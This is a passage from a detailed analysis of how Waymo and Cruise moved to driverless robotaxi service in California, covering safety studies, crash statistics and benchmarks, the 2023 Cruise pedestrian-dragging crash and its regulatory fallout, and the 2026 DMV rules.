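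The main uncertainty was whether Waymo's performance in Chandler would carry over to San Francisco, which has steep hills, trams, many more pedestrians and cyclists, and trucks that stop in the traffic lane. The Jaguar also had newer sensors than the Chandler minivans. The Phoenix record was good evidence that Waymo could run cars without drivers, but much weaker evidence of how often the Jaguars would crash in San Francisco. Starting with employees was a sensible response because it kept the number of trips small and every passenger could report problems in detail.

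Waymo published four main studies of its safety between 2021 and the CPUC's vote in August 2023. Only the first was available when the company removed the specialists.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, published that study in March 2021 as *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. They used crash records to reconstruct the vehicles' movements in 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. For some crashes they ran two simulations, replacing a different vehicle each time, which brought the total to 91.

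In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the road user who had started the conflict, for instance by running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the vehicle that had to respond, avoiding 32 crashes and making four less severe. The last three did not change because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind each time.

The 39 responses are more informative than the 52 perfect results. Many fatal crashes begin with a driver who is speeding, drunk or ignoring a signal, and software that obeys traffic law will not start a crash that way. A set of human crashes also can't test for mistakes that only software makes, such as the labeling fault in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

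The study covered Chandler's streets and the crashes that people had there, so it also could not show how the cars would do in San Francisco.

### Comparing Waymo with an attentive driver

A careful person might also have avoided 32 of the 39 crashes. Waymo therefore compared its software with a model it built of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model's reaction time depends on how quickly a situation stops looking normal, so it responds sooner to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts slowly out of its lane.

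*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company used this comparison before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, which shared the same hardware and software. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect conflicts.** Staff gather dangerous situations that other road users start, using human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge of the area.
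2. **Build simulations.** They turn each situation into a simulation, based on data from a test track or public roads, or on invented sensor data.
3. **Run both drivers.** The Waymo software and the attentive model each face the same situation.
4. **Compare the harm.** Waymo compares the number of collisions and the risk of serious injury across groups of similar situations, and uses the model's performance as the standard to meet.

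An always attentive driver is a demanding standard, since real drivers look at their phones, get tired and drink. The standard also gave Waymo a threshold for passing, which the company's 2020 papers had lacked.

The results Waymo published for San Francisco covered only examples of the situations it had considered. In a companion study, Scanlon and colleagues ran Waymo's software and the model of an attentive driver through 16 of the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler. The software avoided 12 of them (75 percent) and the model avoided 10 (62.5 percent). That difference is too small to establish that the software was better, but it suggests that the software was at least comparable in such conflicts.

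The tests covered only conflicts that someone else started. A car can pass all of them and still stop in a bus lane or drive over a fire hose. The method may have informed Waymo's decision in March 2022, but the company published it months after the first employee rides, so outsiders could not have used it to check that decision at the time.

### The first million miles

By January 2023 Waymo's cars had driven a million miles with no employee on board, in the Phoenix area and San Francisco combined. *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System at One Million Miles* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, describes all 20 contacts that occurred during those miles. Two were serious enough for a federal database of crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and in one of these a driver looking at a phone ran into the back of a Waymo car. In 11 of the 20,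 another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo car. None involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and Waymo knew of no injuries.

This record has none of the gaps of a record with safety drivers, but it covers few miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a million miles without an injury is consistent with a true rate of up to three injury crashes per million miles. US drivers have about one police-reported injury crash every two million miles, and the rate is higher on city streets. Average human drivers could easily have covered the same distance without an injury.

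The 20 contacts amount to more than twice the rate predicted by the replays from Chandler, which was 7.5 per million miles without an operator. The difference shows that Waymo could not assume that a contact rate from one place would hold in another. It doesn't prove that the replays were wrong, because San Francisco's streets are denser and the cars were different.

All of this evidence was available before the August 2023 vote, but most of it came too late to inform the removal of the specialists in March 2022.

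In March 2023, Favarò and colleagues explained in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* how Waymo combines such evidence. They divide hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software, its behavior in traffic, and the company's operations, such as remote support and maintenance. For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, gathers evidence, and continues to check the result after launch. Reviewers then assess whether the argument would establish safety if the evidence were sound, and whether the evidence is sound.

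The paper explained what a good safety case would contain but did not present the safety case for San Francisco. It left out the criteria the cars had to meet there and their results, so readers could judge only Waymo's method.

### The city's objections

On December 12, 2022, Waymo asked for permission to charge for driverless rides. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* records that the request covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, an area the DMV had already approved.

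In their response to Waymo's application to the CPUC, SFMTA and two other city agencies wrote that they did not oppose commercial service and that Waymo had tried to address several of the city's concerns. They objected to the "blanket approval" that Waymo wanted, which would let the company increase its fleet, hours and area without asking permission. The city's transport and planning directors commented on the draft decision in SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023), dated May 31.

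The fire department's complaint was more urgent. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the department had publicly reported 55 incidents in a year and a half, most in the last few months. Robotaxis had stopped on fire hoses and driven into emergency scenes where lights were flashing. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said of the cars, "They're not ready for prime time."

Cars also got stuck. At a hearing on August 7, Waymo said its staff had to retrieve cars 58 times in the first half of 2023, and Cruise reported 177 retrievals in a slightly longer period. Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Waymo was operating 250 cars, while Cruise had 300 at night and 100 by day. A safety driver would have ended most of these stops within seconds by driving the car away.

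Waymo replied that it met the requirements the CPUC had set in 2020, and that the city was trying to reopen settled rules. It pointed to its million miles without a reported injury and said it would expand gradually. Disability advocates supported the application, arguing that the cars offered more independence than ordinary ride-hailing.

Waymo and the city were mostly arguing about different risks. Waymo's evidence concerned collisions, so it did not cover incidents such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for three minutes. The harm from such a delay depends on the fire. To answer the fire department, Waymo would have needed to show how often its cars entered emergency scenes and how long they delayed crews, but neither Waymo nor the CPUC published those figures. The department's count combined two companies and did not adjust for distance driven, but it was still a reason to expect that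 more cars would cause more obstruction.

### The vote of August 10, 2023

The commissioners voted three to one to approve both companies' applications. The decision changed less than much of the coverage suggested, because both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). The vote let them charge fares, which removed an important financial reason to keep the fleets small.

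Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma voted no. She wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes and asked for a delay until November 1. Mission Local (2023) reported that Commissioner John Reynolds, a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, took part in the vote. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the permit marked "the true beginning of our commercial operations in San Francisco".

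On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit. SFMTA (2023) objected that the permit set no limits on area, hours or fleet size. The city later argued that the CPUC had only checked the application against its minimum requirements and had not required Waymo to count how often its cars got in firefighters' way. The CPUC did keep the power to change, suspend or revoke the permits.

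On August 17, a Cruise robotaxi with a passenger inside collided with a fire truck at an intersection. The next day, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the agency investigated.

### How Cruise removed its drivers

Cruise had started testing in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel in December 2020. It gave its first driverless rides to employees in November 2021 and to the public in February 2022, free of charge and late at night. On June 2, 2022, it received the state's first permit to charge for driverless rides, which covered part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour.

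These limits made the early service safer than a full service would have been, because there is less traffic late at night and crashes at low speeds do less harm. Cruise soon increased its fleet and hours, although two crashes had exposed faults in how its software predicted movement.

The night after Cruise received its permit, one of its cars stopped in an intersection while turning left, and an oncoming Toyota hit it, injuring people in both vehicles. The software had predicted that the Toyota would turn right. Cruise recalled the software in 80 cars. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The bus's rear section had blocked the car's view of the front section, but the software still used the front section to predict the bus's movement, so the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars.

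### The evidence Cruise cited

In April 2023 Cruise reported on its first million driverless miles. It said its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, 92 percent fewer collisions as the main contributor, and 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

The human benchmark came from a study that Cruise commissioned from university researchers. *Establishing a Crash Rate Benchmark Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Human Ridehail Data* (Flannagan, Leslie and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.6 million miles that people drove for ride-hail services in San Francisco. The vehicles carried recording equipment, so the researchers could include small contacts that nobody had reported to the police. They found about 65 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,400 miles.

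This was a better benchmark than police records because it used the same city and the same kind of work. In September 2023, Cruise applied the finished version to its first million miles. The cars' record had not changed, but the new human figure increased their advantage to 65 percent fewer collisions, 94 percent fewer collisions in which the Cruise car was the main contributor, and 74 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

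A 65 percent reduction implies about 23 crashes in that million miles, enough to make it likely that Cruise's cars had fewer collisions than the human drivers. The comparison may be biased, because Cruise did much of its driverless driving late at night, while the human drivers also worked other hours. Cruise also judged for itself who was the main contributor to each crash.

Waymo had 20 contacts in its first million miles, and Cruise had about 23 crashes. The companies defined these events differently, and Waymo drove more of its miles in easier places, but the totals did not suggest that one fleet was much more dangerous than the other.

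The Cruise figures also came after the company had removed its safety drivers. They could support the wider permit in August 2023, but when Cruise first let the public ride without a driver in February 2022, outsiders had little data besides the disengagement count.

### October 2, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

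Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was meant to pull out of traffic after a side collision but stay where it was after a frontal one. It stopped the second time because the woman's body was obstructing a rear wheel, and the software treated the wheel's slipping as a mechanical fault.

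*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists several earlier failures. The software did not recognize that the Nissan in the next lane was about to hit the pedestrian, which would have been a reason to slow down. The software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. While the robotaxi was dragging her, her legs were partly in view of one of its cameras, but the software did not detect her.

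A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, because the pedestrian landed in front of the car with very little warning, but would probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that Cruise's remote assistance staff, who worked for a contractor, seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately. They could not stop the car because it did not need their permission to move.

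### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise managers met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel. None of the Cruise staff in the meetings pointed it out. They meant to let officials see it in the full video, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Its statements to journalists and its first written crash report to NHTSA described the Nissan's role but left out the dragging.

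*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* recounts that Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC's permits depend on the DMV's, so Cruise also lost its right to charge for rides with a safety driver, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists that permit as suspended. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in every city. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

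The penalties were small for a company of this size. In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It returned to the road that year with safety drivers in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, but on December 10 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

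### Could anyone have found the fault beforehand?

More miles with safety drivers would almost certainly not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only after the car had hit a person. At that point a safety driver takes over, so no one sees what the software would have done next.

The replays that Waymo used in Chandler would not have helped either, because each simulation ended at the first impact. A similar replay of a Cruise takeover could have predicted that the car would hit a pedestrian, but not what it would do to her afterwards.

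Cruise had also driven too few driverless miles to expect a serious injury of this kind. In its November 2023 recall, it estimated that one might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the expected number over its entire history was between 0.05 and 0.5. In the collision figures, the event would have counted as one more crash in which another driver was mainly to blame.

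A hazard analysis could have found the problem if engineers had asked what the car would do after hitting someone, and whether it could be sure that nobody was underneath before it moved. They could then have staged the case on a closed track with a dummy, or fed the software false information about where an impact had occurred. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also suggests making the car wait after a crash with a pedestrian until remote staff confirm that it can move, which would have worked without fixing the software.

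Cruise had reasons to think of these tests before the crash, although they are easier to think of afterward. Human drivers know that they must stop after hitting someone, and fire departments are familiar with people being trapped under vehicles. The bus crash in March had also shown that Cruise's software could make a bad prediction when part of an object disappeared from view. That fault was different, but it was a reason to test similar cases.

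The California DMV's 2018 rules required applicants to describe how their cars would stop safely if the technology failed, including by moving away from the traffic lanes where practicable. The rules did not require applicants to say when a car should stay still, so Cruise could answer everything on the application form even though its cars had a dangerous rule for what to do after a crash.

### What California changed in 2026

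The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and is phasing in some of them. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes several that directly address San Francisco's complaints. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed, and companies must then direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Police can issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

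After a power outage on December 20, 2025, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency told the California Public Utilities Commission of three events in which automated cars had directly affected the fire department's response.

The new rules also require companies to report much more data, including stuck cars, hard braking and miles driven. Under the California DMV's testing rules, when a test driver takes over because the system has failed, the company must report it "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened otherwise. Companies can still use these simulations to interpret takeovers, but they can no longer leave one out because the simulation showed no harm. The DMV can also respond to a problem without suspending the whole permit, for instance by reducing the fleet or ordering a company to put a person back in its test cars.

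A robotaxi company must now complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver in the area it wants to serve before it starts driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before it first applies to deploy. This is the first minimum mileage in California's rules, and it is low. If a fleet drove 50,000 miles without a contact, its true rate could still be as high as 60 contacts per million miles under the 3/*n* rule. Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had about 65. The requirement can therefore exclude a company that has barely tested its cars, but meeting it can't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and it shows almost nothing about serious crashes.

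The safety case requirement is a larger change. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe its safety case and the supporting evidence, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. An expert reading Cruise's case could have asked what happens after the car hits a pedestrian, though the rules do not guarantee that anyone will ask. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules also leave "unreasonable risk" undefined, so the DMV still has wide discretion in deciding whether a safety case is sufficient.

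Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the CPUC's separate requirements did not change. In August 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to more of Northern and Southern California and its use of a new vehicle, the Ojai. The application drew 29 supportive responses, as well as protests from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee (CPUC, 2026).

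## Waymo's move into more cities and the crash record it cites, 2023–2026

Waymo began carrying the public in San Diego within weeks of that approval, and in Denver and Tampa at the same time. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the number of cities with driverless rides for the public at 14, up from the 11 that Quartz (2026) listed in July. Las Vegas had riders by October, which brought the total to 15 metropolitan areas, compared with two at the start of 2023. The total was still 15 in November.

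When Waymo removes safety drivers in a new city, it now cites the crash record from cities where its cars already operate without them. That record is much larger than any it had when it removed them in Chandler or San Francisco. Its value for a new city depends on how Waymo counts crashes, which human drivers it compares its cars with, and how well one city's results predict another's.

### How Waymo opens a city

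Waymo starts in a new city by mapping the streets and driving them with specialists at the wheel. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that the company would do both in Germany. Staff then compare the software's driving with what Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls a "proven baseline" and look for local features that the software handles less well. Engineers adjust the software where necessary, test the changes on the road and in simulation, and include them in a regular release. Waymo wrote that these local differences were "becoming fewer with every city".

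Next the specialists leave the cars, and employees ride alone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced this step for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa on July 8. Waymo then invites people from a waiting list, and eventually anyone with the app can book a ride. Waymo began taking public riders in Dallas in February 2026, and nearly 150,000 people had ridden there by the time it opened the service to everyone on August 4.

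Waymo's first service areas are small. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reported zones of 25 to 60 square miles for Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Waymo expands these zones later, so the operational design domain keeps growing after public rides begin.

The table gives approximate dates for five cities. Waymo had made earlier test visits to some of them, so the dates refer only to the work that led to the current service.

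| City | Specialists began driving | Driverless operation began | First public driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 2022 | Early 2023 | October 2023 |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | 2024 | Early 2025 | June 2025 |
| Miami | Early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Denver | September 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 2026 |

Waymo now spends less time between running its first empty cars in a city and admitting public riders. This stage lasted about a year in Austin, two months in Miami, and less than two months in Denver by the count in Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. The supervised stage before it has not become much shorter, and took most of a year in both Miami and Denver. Waymo learns how its cars behave alone on a city's streets during the driverless stage, so it now collects less local driverless evidence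 before it admits the public and relies more on its record in other cities.

Waymo had logged about one million driverless miles when it removed the specialists in Los Angeles. Two weeks before the July 2026 announcement, it published an analysis of more than 220 million miles.

### How Waymo clears a new vehicle

A new vehicle model also starts with a specialist on board. In July 2026, Waymo was doing this with the Hyundai IONIQ 5 to validate the system before driving the car empty. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that the Ojai, a van with the sixth generation of Waymo's sensors and software, became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Even a version of the Ojai with new seats, trim and a phone charger was road-tested in October before it carried passengers.

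In the formal part of the process, according to Waymo's website, staff assess each new combination of hardware and software against acceptance criteria for the three layers that Favarò and colleagues set out in 2023. Waymo has published the criteria, but its launch announcements do not include the results for a given vehicle or city.

Waymo entered Denver, San Diego and Tampa with its new vehicle, the Ojai. The Ojai had already carried riders in other cities, but most of the driverless miles Waymo cites come from the older Jaguars, which have different sensors.

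### Which crashes count

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page called the Safety Impact Hub. It takes the crashes from its own reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and sorts them by outcome:

- a crash in which anyone reportedly suffered an injury;
- a crash in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, with a separate count for airbags in the Waymo car;
- a crash that seriously injured or killed someone.

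The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records do not count such vehicles as crashed. It also leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison.

To classify a crash as serious, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown", so the newest serious-injury figures may be slightly too low.

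Outsiders can check much of this because Waymo lets anyone download the mileage, the report number of each crash and the categories it assigned. Waymo and Cruise published far less when they removed their safety drivers in San Francisco.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Police records omit most minor collisions, so Waymo cannot directly compare its crash total with a police total. It builds the human benchmark in four steps.

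1. Researchers take police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep passenger vehicles on surface streets.
2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts one vehicle at a time, so the second figure is the right one to use.
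3. They divide each area into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by how much Waymo drives there. A fleet that works mostly downtown gets a downtown benchmark.
4. For injury crashes, they assume that 32 percent never reach the police, an estimate that NHTSA published in 2023. This multiplies the police count by about 1.47. Airbag and serious-injury crashes get no such correction.

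The third step has a large effect because benchmark crash rates differ so much between cities. Through June 2026, the benchmark for injury crashes was 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A national average would hide this difference, and Waymo advises against using one.

The under-reporting correction is easier to question, since Waymo acknowledges that the true share of unreported crashes may vary from place to place. Without the correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, still well above Waymo's rate of 0.67. The reduction would be 74 percent instead of the 82 percent Waymo reports.

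Time of day is a more awkward omission. The hub cannot adjust for it because the human mileage data are annual averages, yet Waymo (2023), the company's own account of its first million driverless miles, said that a meaningful comparison has to account for hours of operation, weather and road type. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night than human drivers do, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears. The advantage is smaller than it appears if Waymo's share is lower.

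### A worked example

In data through December 2025, Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles and 544 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent.

The expected number of crashes is the human benchmark rate multiplied by the miles Waymo drove. If 544 fewer crashes is an 82 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 663 crashes over those miles and Waymo had about 119. These counts are slightly off because the percentage is rounded. The hub's more exact reduction of 81.69 percent gives 666 expected crashes and 122 observed, which agrees with its published rates of 3.90 and 0.71 per million miles.

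Crash counts vary by chance even when the underlying risk stays the same. Waymo models this variation with the Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If the expected count is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is *e*^(−*λ*)*λ*^*k*/*k*!.

From 122 observed crashes, the exact Poisson method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 101 to 146. Dividing by the 666 expected crashes turns this into a reduction of between 78 and 85 percent. (For the percentages on the hub, Waymo uses a related calculation. It pools the human and Waymo crashes and asks what share of the total would be Waymo's if both had the same rate per mile.)

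The interval is narrow because 122 is a fairly large number, but it accounts only for chance, not for errors in the under-reporting estimate or the mileage data. Such errors would have to be very large to close the gap for injury crashes.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, with an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 1,024 expected crashes and 183 observed. Waymo wrote in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong because the 841 figure is itself an estimate.

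### Serious crashes and the meaning of zero

The serious-injury results look even better. Through June 2026, Waymo reported 55 fewer of these crashes than expected, a 95 percent reduction, which implies 58 expected and three observed. The same calculation through December 2025 gives 38 expected and three observed. The 100 million miles driven between those dates therefore added about 20 expected crashes and no observed ones, although police reports may still be missing for some recent crashes. Because only three crashes were observed, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85 to 99 percent.

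Judging by the percentages for each city, two of the three crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had none. How much evidence of safety a zero provides depends on how many crashes an average fleet would have had. With *k* set to zero, the Poisson formula gives *e*^(−*λ*), the chance that a fleet no safer than local drivers would have no crashes by luck.

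| Place | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | Under 0.01 percent |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15 percent |
| A new city, average benchmark | 1 million | 0.2 | 81 percent |

Luck could reasonably explain Waymo's crash record in Atlanta, but it is a poor explanation for the record in Los Angeles. In a new city, a first million miles without a serious crash is expected whether or not the cars are safe. At the average benchmark rate, a city would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash before luck became unlikely, which matches the 3/*n* rule. Injury crashes of any severity can be used to judge safety sooner, because an average fleet would have about four in its first million miles and a record with none would already be unusual.

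### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 3.3 deaths. A fleet with that average rate would have no deaths over that distance about 4 percent of the time, and one or none about 16 percent of the time.

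Waymo's record includes a death in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. No robotaxi could easily have prevented that, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it, just as the human figures include drivers who were hit while waiting at a light. The national rate is also a rough guide because it covers freeways and rural roads.

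The better reason to expect fewer deaths is that deaths and serious injuries often result from the same kinds of crash, and Waymo has very few of those. Waymo also notes that its cars obey speed limits and cites the simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler. This indirect evidence makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't establish how much lower it is.

### The published studies

The hub extends a series of papers, most of them by Waymo staff. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with police records at 7.1 million miles and again at 56.7 million. Di Lillo and colleagues, in two studies led by the insurer Swiss Re, instead used liability claims, which don't depend on what gets reported to the police. Three of these four papers had passed peer review when the hub's text was last updated, and the larger insurance study was still listed as under review.

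The main outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its staff read the written accounts of 736 public-road crashes and judged which ones a person would normally have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22 percent met that standard, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

| Study | Driverless miles | Measure | Result against human drivers |
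|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 3.8 million | Insurance claims | 76 percent fewer for property damage, none for bodily injury |
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes; injury crashes | 55 percent fewer; 80 percent fewer |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88 percent fewer for property damage, 92 percent fewer for bodily injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68 percent fewer |
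| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Eleven types of crash | Largest reduction at intersections |

The IIHS result is especially important because the researchers did not work for Waymo and used their own rule for which crashes to count. Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study's data run from 2021 to 2024, so they do not cover the newest software or cities.

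The results in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* vary more by city than Waymo's own. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that differences in what gets reported to the police may explain the San Francisco figure. That seems plausible, since Waymo's own comparison for the city, which is based on injuries, shows a 90 percent reduction. Given this disagreement, no single percentage is a reliable measure of a fleet's safety.

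### Where the remaining crashes come from

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions. Through June 2026, it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169, and 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404. Software that stops at red lights and monitors traffic in every direction can avoid most intersection crashes, but it can do little to stop a distracted driver from hitting the car from behind.

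Waymo cars may sometimes surprise the drivers behind them by braking abruptly, but not enough to raise the overall rate at which other vehicles hit them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested part of the braking explanation with federal crash reports from several companies. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could produce such a ratio, but IIHS found that other vehicles ran into Waymo cars 40 percent less often per mile than into human-driven ones.

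Jang also found that about 52 percent of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28 percent of those with a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

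Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes were down 82 percent, almost exactly as much as injury crashes, which is good evidence against the claim that empty cars account for most of the reduction. They may still account for some of it, and empty cars also add miles that a private driver would not have driven.

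### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which is why Streetsblog USA called the human standard "way too low". David Zipper raised a related doubt, that nobody yet knows how a robotaxi trip compares with an equivalent human-driven one. A passenger who would otherwise have taken an Uber would have had a professional driver and perhaps a fairly new car, and so a lower risk than average.

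Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. It also says that public data on ride-hail drivers are too thin for a comparison across many kinds of crash. The larger insurance study offers a partial substitute, a benchmark of recent car models. Compared with those, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims. This makes it unlikely that old vehicles explain much of the gap, though it doesn't show how Waymo compares with better drivers.

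In 2023, Cruise commissioned a study of San Francisco ride-hail drivers that shows a closer comparison is possible, at least for minor crashes in one city. Waymo or, preferably, a regulator could pay for similar studies elsewhere.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a lower average crash rate isn't enough for safety, because a fleet with a lower average can still drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto particular people. A company could then answer any specific complaint by citing its average. Crash totals also omit harm that doesn't involve a collision, as when fire crews were blocked in San Francisco. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a repost of a Verge article, describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

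### Does the record carry over to a new city?

The best evidence that Waymo's safety record carries over to new cities comes from the cities where it already operates. Its rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, a fairly small spread. The lowest human benchmark was 1.95, in Phoenix. Even if drivers in Waymo's next city were as safe as those in Phoenix, Waymo's rate there would have to be more than twice its Los Angeles rate to be as high as theirs. In Atlanta, which Waymo entered recently, it had about seven injury crashes, compared with the 56 predicted by the human benchmark.

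The rate of minor crashes in one city is a less reliable guide to the rate in another. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, asked how an insurer should price coverage in a city with no driverless record. Jang estimates that between June 2025 and April 2026, Waymo reported 2.9 crashes of any kind per million miles in Phoenix, about 7 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 10.2 in Austin. A single average rate for all four cities predicted each city's crash count poorly.

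Some of that spread is probably an artifact of how Jang estimated each city's recent mileage. Jang divided Waymo's recent miles among the cities by their share of all miles to date, but Austin's mileage roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. Jang therefore almost certainly underestimated Austin's recent mileage and overestimated its crash rate, and did the reverse for Phoenix.

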